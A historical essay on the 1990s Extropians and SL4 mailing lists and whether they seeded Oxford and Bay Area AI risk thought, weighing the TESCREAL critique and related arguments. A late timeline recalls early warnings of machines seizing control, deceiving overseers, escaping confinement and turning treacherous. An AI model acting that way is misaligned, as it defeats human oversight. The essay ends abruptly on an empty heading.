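# The 1990s transhumanist mailing lists and the origins of AI risk thought in Oxford and the Bay Area

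## The mailing lists, the people on them and what is in dispute

The transhumanist mailing lists were email groups where people in the 1990s and early 2000s argued about life extension, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and the distant future. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Its main forum in the 1990s was the Extropians list, which belonged to the Extropy Institute in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky later started the SL4 list for the narrower subject of superhuman intelligence.

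Several people who wrote to these lists later led research on the risks of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, and Anders Sandberg worked with him there. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Robin Hanson, an economist, was a research associate at FHI when MIRI published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a record of his long argument with Yudkowsky. Writers on the subject disagree about how much this shared past explains the origins of AI risk thought.

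### How an email list worked

A subscriber to an email list sends a message to a single address, and a program forwards it to every other subscriber. Replies reach the whole list the same way. They usually quote a few lines of the earlier message, with a ">" in front of each, so that a reader joining mid-argument can see what the writer is answering. One discussion on the Extropians list in September 1998 continued this way for two weeks. Whoever ran a list decided who could join and what they could discuss.

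Mailing lists leave a better record than conversation does. Each message carries a name and a date, and many end with a signature giving the writer's employer and address. From July 1996, messages to the Extropians list also appeared in a web archive. The archives have gaps, but much survives. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a search tool built by a member of the discussion site LessWrong, opened with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Those figures exclude private email between members and people who read the list but never wrote to it.

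### From *Extropy* magazine to the Extropians list

The list grew out of the magazine *Extropy*. Max More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s, then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. The Observer (1995) reported that he met Tom Morrow there and that the two began to develop their ideas together. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), they published 50 copies of the first issue in August or September 1988. They used "extropy" as a metaphor for the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics.

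Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some of the Extropians, dated the email list to 1991 and the group's first conference to 1994. Sources disagree about when the Extropy Institute was founded. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) says More and Morrow founded it in 1992, which would make the list older than the organisation that ran it. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* and a later history, *The Subculture*, both give 1990.

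Some subscribers also knew one another in person. The first conference took place in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley, on 30 April and 1 May 1994. The night before, Russell Whitaker held a party at a house in nearby Cupertino that its residents called the Nexus. He sent the invitation, *PARTY: Pre-Extro I conference party* (Whitaker, 1994), to the Extropians list, a separate list for Bay Area Extropians, and the Cypherpunks list, whose members promoted encryption to protect privacy. The most committed Extropians had their own handshake, and several followed More and Morrow in taking new names.

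Many others kept more distance. Bostrom remembered the list and the conferences as a "hangout place" for people who enjoyed futuristic ideas but "were not necessarily joiners", and he named Hanson and Sandberg among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. He was not a neutral witness, since he had co-founded a newer organization, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998. But he also credited the Extropians' list with introducing many people to transhumanist views, and wrote that its best exchanges were far ahead of anything in print.

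### The Extropian principles

More wrote down what Extropians had in common and revised the text several times. When the list moved to a new server in July 1996, More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, posted a version with five principles for the benefit of newer subscribers. In September 1998 he asked the list to criticise a draft with seven, in *Extropian Principles 3.0: Please comment on new version draft*. The seven in More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, are these:

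- Perpetual Progress (in 1996, "Boundless Expansion"). Extropians seek more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits. They expect life to spread beyond the Earth.
- Self-Transformation. People should keep improving themselves morally, intellectually and physically, through critical thinking, personal responsibility and experiment.
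- Practical Optimism (in 1996, "Dynamic Optimism"). People should act on positive expectations. Blind faith and pessimism both lead to passivity.
- Intelligent Technology. Science and technology are the means of getting past the "natural" limits that biology, culture and environment impose.
- Open Society (in 1996, "Spontaneous Order"). Societies should protect free speech and experiment, decentralise power and prefer exchange to compulsion.
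- Self-Direction (new in 1998). Individuals should think independently, take responsibility for their lives and respect others.
- Rational Thinking (new in 1998). Extropians prefer reason to faith and welcome criticism of their own beliefs.

The fifth principle changed most. In 1996 More tied spontaneous order to the free market. He listed democracy alongside tribalism and feudalism, and looked forward to a move away from it towards a system of autonomous agents coordinated by the economy. In 1998 he allowed that people could pursue Extropian goals under many kinds of open society. He announced the replacement of "Spontaneous Order" that October in *Extropian Principles 3.0: Final (?) version now up*, after list members had commented, but it is unclear how far their comments caused the change. In 2000 Goertzel, a critic, still described the great majority of Extropians as radical libertarians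 who wanted little or no government.

Subscribing to the list did not commit anyone to these principles, and More himself introduced them in 1996 as attitudes that Extropians shared "to various degrees". The principles contain very little about danger from AI, and nothing about the possibility that it might destroy humanity. The 1996 text lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that would speed up humanity's transformation. More wrote that Extropians favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but would not stifle progress, and he attacked environmentalists for their "doomsday predictions".

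### Superintelligence, the singularity and the SL4 list

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The argument that one might arrive suddenly is older than the lists. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people could. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the science fiction author Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

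This expected transformation is usually called the singularity, but list members did not all mean the same thing by the word. More's 1996 text defined it as a future time when everything would be so different, and changing so fast, that nobody today could foresee life beyond it. He added that only some Extropians expected one. Vinge reduced his view to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the progress that follows would be harder for people to understand than any in the past. He made them in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, now included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky defined the singularity simply as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence by technology.

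Very rapid change without any superhuman mind could count as a singularity under More's definition but not under Yudkowsky's. Two members could therefore both say they expected the singularity and be predicting different events. In a 2001 post to the list, *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky reposted a letter he had written to a programming magazine objecting to the looser usage.

By then members had begun to leave for smaller lists. In September 1998 one member set up a list on the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it, and another advertised a list on ways to prepare for the singularity and survive it, according to the thread *Singularity mailing list*. Yudkowsky started his own list in April 1999 and, in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), invited people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. He called the Extropians list "the original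 parent" of his and reported three recurring complaints about it: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor messages.

His rules addressed those complaints. He approved each new member himself, and applicants could send him their intended first message as evidence. He wanted people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and because money was scarcer than brains, he proposed to admit almost any millionaire with a slight interest. He wanted most messages to be announcements. He ruled out philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians list.

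The SL4 list kept this preference for a narrow subject. Its name comes from a scale of "shock levels" that Yudkowsky devised in 1999 to sort people by the future technologies they could contemplate calmly. The scale has four levels above zero, with large-scale space exploration at the second and superhuman intelligence at the fourth. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, explained that a person's level was meant to measure what no longer shocked them. Readers often took it to be whatever technology fascinated them. The name SL4 thus meant that members would not stop to persuade newcomers that superhuman intelligence was worth discussing. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky told prospective visitors that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and that its members preferred advanced topics to the basics.

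The scale was an imperfect guide to what people believed, because someone can discuss superintelligence without alarm and still think it will never exist. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later LessWrong post, objects instead that people tended to assume that those at higher levels were better informed. It attributes this to a habit of picturing one most likely future instead of giving each technology a probability.

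### Where the participants were in 1998

In 1998 the people who would later lead AI risk work lived far apart, and most of them had other occupations. Bostrom was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, where his *Curriculum Vitae* lists him from 1996 to 2000. Sandberg was studying neuroscience in Sweden. Hanson was in the Bay Area, at the University of California, Berkeley, but his signature that September identified him as a health policy scholar in the School of Public Health.

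More ran the Extropy Institute from southern California. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) gives a postal address in Marina del Rey, on the Los Angeles coast. Eric Drexler made the case for molecular nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare for the technology and make it safe. The Bay Area therefore had an organisation concerned with the dangers of a future technology, but its concern was nanotechnology rather than AI.

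Yudkowsky is the hardest to place. He had no university post, and his list messages carried no employer's address until he had an institute of his own. The best clue to where he lived dates only from around 2004, when the SL4 chat page gave its times for Atlanta, Georgia, under the joking name "Singularity Standard Time". The Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, introduced him in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* as one of its Senior Associates.

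There was no Oxford circle in 1998. Max More had left Oxford before the first issue of *Extropy* appeared, and Bostrom did not take up a post there until 2003. The Bay Area had Extropians, conferences and Drexler's Foresight Institute, but it had no organisation devoted to risks from AI. In September 1999, Yudkowsky was still finding out how to start an institute. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked the list who had founded the Extropy and Foresight Institutes, where their first money came from and how they had found volunteers.

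Yudkowsky dated the Singularity Institute's creation to July 2000 in a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*. Some histories say 2005, but that cannot be right, because Goertzel described the institute in September 2000 as a product of discussions on the Singularitarian list. The institute's founding does not mark the start of the Bay Area circle, because the SL4 list's clock was set to a time zone outside the Bay Area's, which suggests the institute began elsewhere. The Bay Area circle formed in the later 2000s around the institute and the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Tyler Emerson, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel founded in 2006, according to *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*. The Oxford circle formed around FHI from 2005.

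These addresses do not show whether a movement already existed. Mailing lists are useful to people who live far apart, and a group can share aims for years before it has an office.

### What "one network" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "network", which covers at least four different relations.

Contact between people on the list is the easiest thing to show. On 11 September 1998 Hanson told the list that he had not answered Bostrom's analysis of nanotechnology and uploading (the transfer of a human mind to a computer), and that he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky, because he wanted everyone to concentrate on Vinge. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were plainly in the same conversation, but the message is no evidence that any of them had changed another's mind.

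Proving influence is harder, since it requires evidence that one person adopted or dropped an idea because of another person. The obvious alternative explanation is that two subscribers could have reached similar views of superintelligence by reading the same works. Good's argument and Vinge's essay were in print, and More's reading list for Extropians recommended Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

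People can influence each other a good deal while disagreeing about what to aim for, so influence does not show that they shared commitments. Evidence of shared commitments would be a statement that several participants endorsed, or a goal that they pursued after the conversation ended. Membership of a list is weak evidence when its regulars included people who "were not necessarily joiners".

The last relation is a lasting shared organisation, with staff, money or a common programme. Here too it is easy to read too much into a connection. SL4 held its first online chat on the Extropy Institute's server, and the SL4 chat page noted "considerable overlap" between the people in the two groups' chat rooms, but it also stated that the groups had no affiliation.

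Three views of the lists differ over which of these relations held, and for how long. On the one-network view, the Oxford and Bay Area circles are parts of one movement that already existed on the lists, which requires that shared commitments lasted from the 1990s into the later institutions. On the meeting-place view, the lists brought together people whose ideas and careers had separate sources, so there was plenty of contact and perhaps some influence, but no common cause that could explain FHI or the Singularity Institute. On the split view, a single movement with shared commitments and organisations later divided into branches with different politics and aims.

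## The view that the lists were one network from the start

Both critics and admirers of the Extropians defend the one-network view. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, use it to explain what they think is wrong with the AI industry. Mollie Gleiberman, of the University of Antwerp, came to it through research on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the ways of doing the most good. The essayist Axios (2025), in *The Future Is Extropian*, means it as praise. Axios traces Bitcoin, AI research and the study of existential risk back to the Extropians list, where cryptographers, economists and philosophers tested one another's ideas. (Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.)

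This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both camps have a reason to present the list as important. Critics want to show where the industry's faults come from, and admirers want the Extropians to get credit for its successes.

### The TESCREAL argument

Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" while writing a paper with Gebru, and the two were using it in public by 2023. The paper, Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), appeared in the journal First Monday. The letters stand for seven sets of ideas, in roughly the order in which they arose:

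- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, the outlook of More's group.
- Singularitarianism, the view that the singularity will bring about a radically better future.
- Cosmism, Goertzel's vision of people merging with technology and leaving biology behind.
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to form truer beliefs and make better decisions.
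- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future.

Gebru and Torres mainly want to explain why companies are now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argue that these ideologies supply much of the motive. Their argument depends on a historical claim, which Torres put most strongly in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), an article for the news site Truthdig. The article describes the seven ideologies as "a single entity extended across time, from the late 1980s up to the present".

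The argument for that claim has four premises:

1. The same people shaped several of the seven ideologies.
2. Each later ideology grew out of earlier ones.
3. Their followers want the same future, in which advanced technology lets people live indefinitely, redesign themselves and settle the universe.
4. The whole tradition descends from twentieth-century eugenics and keeps some of its attitudes.

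Gebru and Torres do not claim that every follower holds every view. Globaia's guide to their paper notes that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

### Shared people

There is good but limited evidence that the same people were involved throughout. Yudkowsky was on the list before he started the rationalist community, and longtermists treat Bostrom's papers as founding documents. Goertzel, who according to Torres gave AGI its name, had also been an Extropian. This shows that they were in contact in the 1990s and that each stayed active for decades afterwards.

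Torres goes further and counts as a "TESCREAList" anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Torres's examples are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, William MacAskill (a co-founder of effective altruism), Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MacAskill, Altman and Bankman-Fried were children in the 1990s. One of Musk's links is that he called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy. People can meet this definition because their interests overlap today, so meeting it does not show that they belong to a network that began on the lists.

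This view also has a selection problem. Anyone who traces today's famous names backwards will find the Extropians list, but about 2,000 people wrote to it, and many went elsewhere. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, names Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo among the prominent members. All three are candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin.

A table of prominent people doesn't show what share of the people who wrote to the list went on to work on AI risk, or what share of the field's founders came from the list. Perhaps only 1 or 2 per cent of the list's writers did so, which would make it odd to call the list an AI risk movement. But those few could still have been most of the field's founders, and then the list would matter a great deal to the origins of AI risk work.

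James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher, object to the whole method. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse the critics of imagining a toxic bundle of ideas promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They also say the critics ignore the progressive political wing that each of the seven philosophies has. Both men argued against the TESCREAL acronym again on the Bungacast podcast, in *Are we living in fast times?* (2025).

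The charge of conspiracy thinking is only partly fair. Bostrom and Yudkowsky stated most of these affiliations openly, and pointing out an overlap is not the same as alleging a secret plan. The point about progressive wings is stronger. If people with opposed politics belonged to the same movements, membership is weak evidence of what someone wanted. Hughes, for example, is a transhumanist who rejected the Extropians' libertarianism, though he is also defending organisations that he helped to build.

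### Shared lineage

According to Torres, Extropianism has mostly disappeared as a separate ideology but passed on its commitment to "perpetual progress", "self-transformation", "rational thinking" and "intelligent technology". These are four of the seven principles in More's 1998 text, and Torres leaves out the other three, Practical Optimism, Open Society and Self-Direction. The omission makes the inheritance look more complete than it was, because later work on AI risk differs most from the Extropians in their optimism about technology and suspicion of government.

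The remaining four are also common outside the lists. Many people who have never heard of More believe in progress and reason, so sharing such beliefs is poor evidence of influence.

Torres also compares the seven ideologies to "a conurbation of movements", in which neighbouring towns have spread until nobody can see the borders. But a conurbation can form from towns with separate origins, so the comparison would suit the meeting-place view at least as well as the idea of a single entity.

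The best-known popular history, Evans's *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023), traces a narrower line. It collects and updates a seven-part series on what came out of the list. It opens with Yudkowsky, "a teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list in the nineties. Evans writes in the first chapter that this "led, via Harry Potter, to today's Effective Altruism and AI Risk movements", referring to the Harry Potter fan fiction Yudkowsky wrote to teach rationality.

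This account of influence is plausible, because Yudkowsky had many readers and some of them changed careers. But it depends on one writer, who could have had the same effect on his readers even if the other people on the list had shared none of his aims.

The people Evans writes about also differ widely. They include the inventors of Bitcoin, effective altruists, several cult-like groups and, in the sixth chapter, a small far-right circle that gathered around the rationalists' website and wanted to replace democracy with monarchy. If they all descend from one mailing list, their common origin did not keep their aims the same. Each further group that a historian traces to the list makes that origin less informative about any one of them.

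Some evidence from the time supports the word "network". In 2000 Goertzel wrote that *Extropy* magazine "seeded the social network that led to the e-mail list", so he was describing ties that existed before the list did. He wrote this before FHI or LessWrong existed, so he could not have been fitting his account to them. His remark shows that a participant saw the Extropians as a connected group, but not that the group agreed about AI.

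People can also be influenced by arguments they openly reject. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) rejects the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relies on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. The paper suggests that the experts had probably absorbed ideas about the singularity themselves, so the surveys made those ideas look scientific. To support this, it would need evidence about what the experts had read. If such ideas were already widespread among AI researchers, Bostrom could have found them without a mailing list.

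Critics of the TESCREAL argument can use the same method against it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to mid-century theological debates about determinism and the Christian millennium. This doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, but it shows how easily a writer can find ancestors for an idea if resemblance is enough to establish descent.

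### A shared vision of the future

Torres argues that people who expect AI to destroy humanity and people who want to build it faster have more in common than they admit. Both groups think advanced technology could produce a wonderful future, but they disagree about how likely AI is to prevent it.

Ozy Brennan, who replied in the magazine Asterisk, accepts a good deal of this. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, takes the examples of Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cost lives. The two share several assumptions:

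- Human minds are not unique.
- The future will become very strange very soon.
- AI is among the technologies that will matter most to it.
- Intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

Brennan compares the movements in the acronym to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both accept elections and free speech. The acronym can therefore help an outsider follow the argument. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted the rest. Effective altruists quite often worry about AI without being transhumanists.

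The analogy shows the limits of the third premise, because Republicans and Democrats share a political system but are separate parties. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, so an institution that served one would obstruct the other. This would be true even if, as Torres could answer, the two want the same outcome and disagree only about how to reach it. Shared assumptions explain why people with opposed aims could argue on the same list for years, but not why anyone would found a particular institute.

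*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) makes a related distinction between a concept, which is general and vague, and a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of it. Many people accept the concept of AI safety, but Torres and Gebru's criticism applies to one conception of it, which includes a view about AGI's place in human history. A researcher can therefore work on safety without joining the tradition that Torres describes, so the growth of the field does not measure the growth of a network.

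The timing is also a problem for Torres's account, in which people began to worry about AI as AGI came closer. Bostrom published his paper on existential risks in 2002, when nobody thought AGI was close, so something else must explain why he was already worried.

### Roots in eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the movement's racism, ableism and other attitudes persist among people who build AI. In their view, talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity helps those people avoid responsibility for the harm they do.

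Part of the evidence is the career of the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The word "transhumanism" dates from 1957, about thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*. To connect Huxley with the mailing lists, a historian would have to show that the Extropians took more from him than the word "transhumanism".

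Torres also classes transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", in which parents rather than the state make the choices. Whether such voluntary choices should be called eugenics is partly a moral question, so historians cannot settle it from archives.

Bostrom's own writing is more direct evidence. His 2002 paper includes "dysgenic pressures" among existential risks, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity became less capable. He gave this risk little weight because, he wrote, measured IQ had been rising for a century and natural evolution was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. In *Superintelligence*, he returned to genetic selection as a way of raising intelligence. This is good evidence about Bostrom but much weaker evidence about the other people on the lists.

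The newest scholarly version of the argument is Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026). They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Citing Gebru and Torres, the paper attributes this omission to the intellectual roots of AI safety.

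The figures describe a real division between two fields, but some of it results from how the study classified papers. Silva and Oduro put each paper in only one category, and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A paper about racial discrimination would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The study did not look at where the safety researchers got their ideas. Researchers with no connection to the Extropians could leave out race for other reasons, such as the habits of technical conferences or funders' preferences.

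### Bostrom's 1996 message

In 1996, Bostrom sent the most notorious message in the Extropians archive. He wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said he liked that sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported these words in January 2023.

Torres had found the email. Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported that Bostrom published an apology on 9 January 2023 after hearing that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. Bostrom (2023) called the email "idiotic and offensive". He had also apologised on the list within a day of sending it.

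Oxford condemned the views in the message and opened an investigation. On 10 August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. Bostrom quotes the finding beneath his apology.

Several critics were not satisfied with his apology. Torres objected that he had apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence. Others objected that he apologised to the public only when exposure was likely. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", which some academics found evasive, according to *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

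Critics also draw conclusions about the people around Bostrom. Torres mentions the message when introducing Extropianism, and Vice connects it with Bostrom's later remarks on "dysgenic pressures". They imply that Bostrom would not have written this way unless he expected his readers to tolerate it, and that the same beliefs about intelligence later shaped the study of existential risk.

The message shows what Bostrom was willing to write to the list in 1996, but not what other members believed. To learn that, someone would have to read the replies, count how many people objected, agreed or ignored it, and check how often similar claims appeared in other discussions. Even if many members had agreed, that would be evidence of a shared prejudice, not of a common plan for AI.

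Oxford's finding concerns Bostrom's views and his apology, not the culture of a 1990s mailing list, so it does not prove the opposite.

The reactions to Bostrom's apology in 2023 are some evidence of relations at that time. Two days after the apology appeared, Sandberg linked to it on Twitter on Bostrom's behalf, according to *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two had known each other since the 1990s, but they had also been colleagues at Oxford for years, which is enough to explain why Sandberg did this. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, "unequivocally" condemned Bostrom's words. An organisation can condemn someone and still share his aims, but the statement does not suggest a network whose members defend one another.

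### Gleiberman's argument that the agenda stayed the same

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, focuses more on what people wanted than on who knew whom. She calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, effective altruism adopted the aims of the late-1990s transhumanists almost intact, but the reasons given to the public changed.

Gleiberman argues that by the late 1990s the Extropians' reputation was a handicap for transhumanists who wanted academics and policymakers to take them seriously. Some of them began to present their aims as humanitarian, an approach she calls "transhumanitarianism", which took two forms.

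One argument was that new technology would save lives. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked potential donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, argued that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young.

The other stressed existential risk, and its main text was Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom estimated that settling nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10^29 additional human lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk matters much more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though his estimate seems to favor speed.

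Suppose a civilisation could last a billion years. Reaching it ten years late would lose one hundred-millionth of its value, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a hundredth of its value, a million times as much. Effective altruists later built longtermism on this argument.

To argue that the agenda survived, Gleiberman compares the goals in the first issue of *Extropy* and on the Extropy Institute's website with the projects that the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's foundation, wanted to support in 2022. She describes an agenda that "remains strikingly the same" and includes superintelligent AI, space settlement, digital minds, prediction markets and charter cities.

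This is better evidence of shared commitments than a list of names, because it compares what people proposed to do in the earlier and later periods. But it counts only the similarities. A fair comparison would also count what disappeared, such as the Extropians' hostility to government, and what effective altruists added, such as malaria nets. One foundation may also be a poor guide to a whole movement.

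Gleiberman describes effective altruism's founders as members of an online subculture that formed in the mid-2000s around Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and others. On that account, most of the founders had read people from the lists but had not taken part themselves. Such influence on a later generation does not require a network that was already united in the 1990s.

Her claim about a Trojan horse depends on the order of events. She holds that the campaign against global poverty was "merely a stepping stone" to the more radical aims. But Torres writes that in the early 2010s some effective altruists "realized" how many people the future might hold and so changed their priorities. If Torres is right, these people cared about poverty first and an argument later changed their minds, so their work on poverty need not have been a disguise.

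Brennan adds that the movement's large funders still divide their money between charities for people alive today and charities for future generations. Gleiberman's answer is that the poverty work protects the movement's reputation. If so, her claim would fit whether the funders kept spending on poverty or stopped, so their spending cannot test it.

### Whether the concern with safety was a strategy

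Gleiberman describes the turn from optimism to safety as a key part of the transhumanists' strategy. She proposes that it works by "inoculation", in which a project's supporters admit its dangers early and so protect it from criticism. In her account, people who warn about superintelligent AI appear responsible and can offer themselves as the experts who will make it safe, while the public starts to take for granted that someone will build it.

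She gives three kinds of evidence for this. First, in a 2002 strategy paper, Hughes advised transhumanists to commit to safety and fairness in order to win support. Second, Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Third, money given in the name of safety helped to build more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off a race across the industry.

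Hughes's paper shows that one leading transhumanist saw the tactical value of safety, but not that Bostrom or Yudkowsky took his advice, and it cannot explain any warning they gave before 2002. Bostrom's remark fits a sincere concern just as well, since someone who wants a technology may also campaign to make it safer. The grant to OpenAI is evidence about consequences rather than motives, and Gleiberman allows that the harm may have been inadvertent.

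The Trojan horse comparison also implies that something was hidden, but Bostrom set out his hopes for a technological future in papers anyone could read. Brennan, replying to similar charges from Torres, says that every social movement raises funds, advises governments and learns to talk to journalists, and that pursuing one's goals "isn't a dark conspiracy." That is fair, but it does not fully answer Gleiberman, because a movement can use ordinary methods and still give the public reasons its leaders do not believe.

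Evidence of intent would have to come from documents written at the time. Any of these would help her case:

- A message in which Bostrom, Yudkowsky or a close colleague proposes to talk about danger because it will make transhumanism more acceptable.
- Private estimates of the risk that are much lower than the ones the same person gave in public.
- A pattern in which warnings appear in texts for outsiders and are missing from discussions among members.

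Other findings would count against it, such as a warning posted to fellow transhumanists, who already supported the technology and did not need reassurance, or a change of plan that lost the writer money or allies. The lists are a good place to look for both, because members were mostly writing for one another. The archives leave out private email, so failing to find a plan there would not prove that nobody had one.

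## The view that the lists were only a meeting place

Bostrom recalled the Extropians list as a "hangout place" for people who "were not necessarily joiners", which fits the view that the members' ideas and careers came from elsewhere.

Four claims support this view:

- Writers had warned about superhuman machines for decades before the lists began.
- Moral philosophers had already explained why human extinction would be so bad.
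- Other people came to study extinction without the help of the lists.
- The founders of effective altruism started from global poverty.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion could still be false, because a mailing list can introduce a new reader to an old idea. The dates when Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others first cited these works help somewhat in tracing how each writer came across them.

Bostrom's history only partly supports this view. He wrote that groups devoted to subjects such as life extension and space colonisation were often isolated from one another in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the Extropy Institute brought such people together, as a meeting place would. But he also credited the institute with helping new combinations of ideas to form, which is a larger role.

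### Warnings about machines before 1993

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, collected early warnings about AI in a timeline that stops at 1993. The entries in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) include these:

- 1863: The novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and urged people to destroy every one of them.
- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and, at some stage, to take control.
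- 1959: I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, six years before his better-known paper on the subject. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.
- 1970: Good argued that an off switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.
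- 1977: In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1*, a program spreads through computer networks, fakes its own death and gathers power in secret.
- 1988: Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threatened humanity's existence. He thought people had little choice but to build them, because only a growing culture could survive other disasters such as asteroids.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, since a mind a million times faster than its guards would find a way to talk itself free.

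Much of later AI risk thought is already here, including rapid self-improvement, the need for the right goals, and deception by the machine. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was the first to have these ideas.

The timeline is weaker evidence about where the two men got these ideas. Muehlhauser chose old texts because they resembled later ones, and he labelled some of them with terms that Bostrom coined much later. Ryan's novel, for example, appears under "the treacherous turn", Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that has behaved well becomes strong enough to stop doing so. Muehlhauser also reported that he found no good idea in his search that he had not met elsewhere. That would be true whether later writers had inherited the old ideas or thought of them again independently.

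Muehlhauser wrote that members of the Extropians list had proposed many important new ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public, so he did not hold the view that the lists were only a meeting place. He did not say which ideas he meant.

One of his entries poses a problem for this view. In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the implications of superhuman machines, and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. The Singularity Institute began thirty years after his proposal. If publishing the ideas had been enough, someone could have founded such a body much earlier. Perhaps the lists supplied the missing group of people who took the ideas seriously. But computers had also become far more powerful by the 1990s, which made superhuman AI seem closer to people outside the lists too, so the delay alone does not show that the lists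 were responsible for the institute's founding.

### How Good's argument reached the lists

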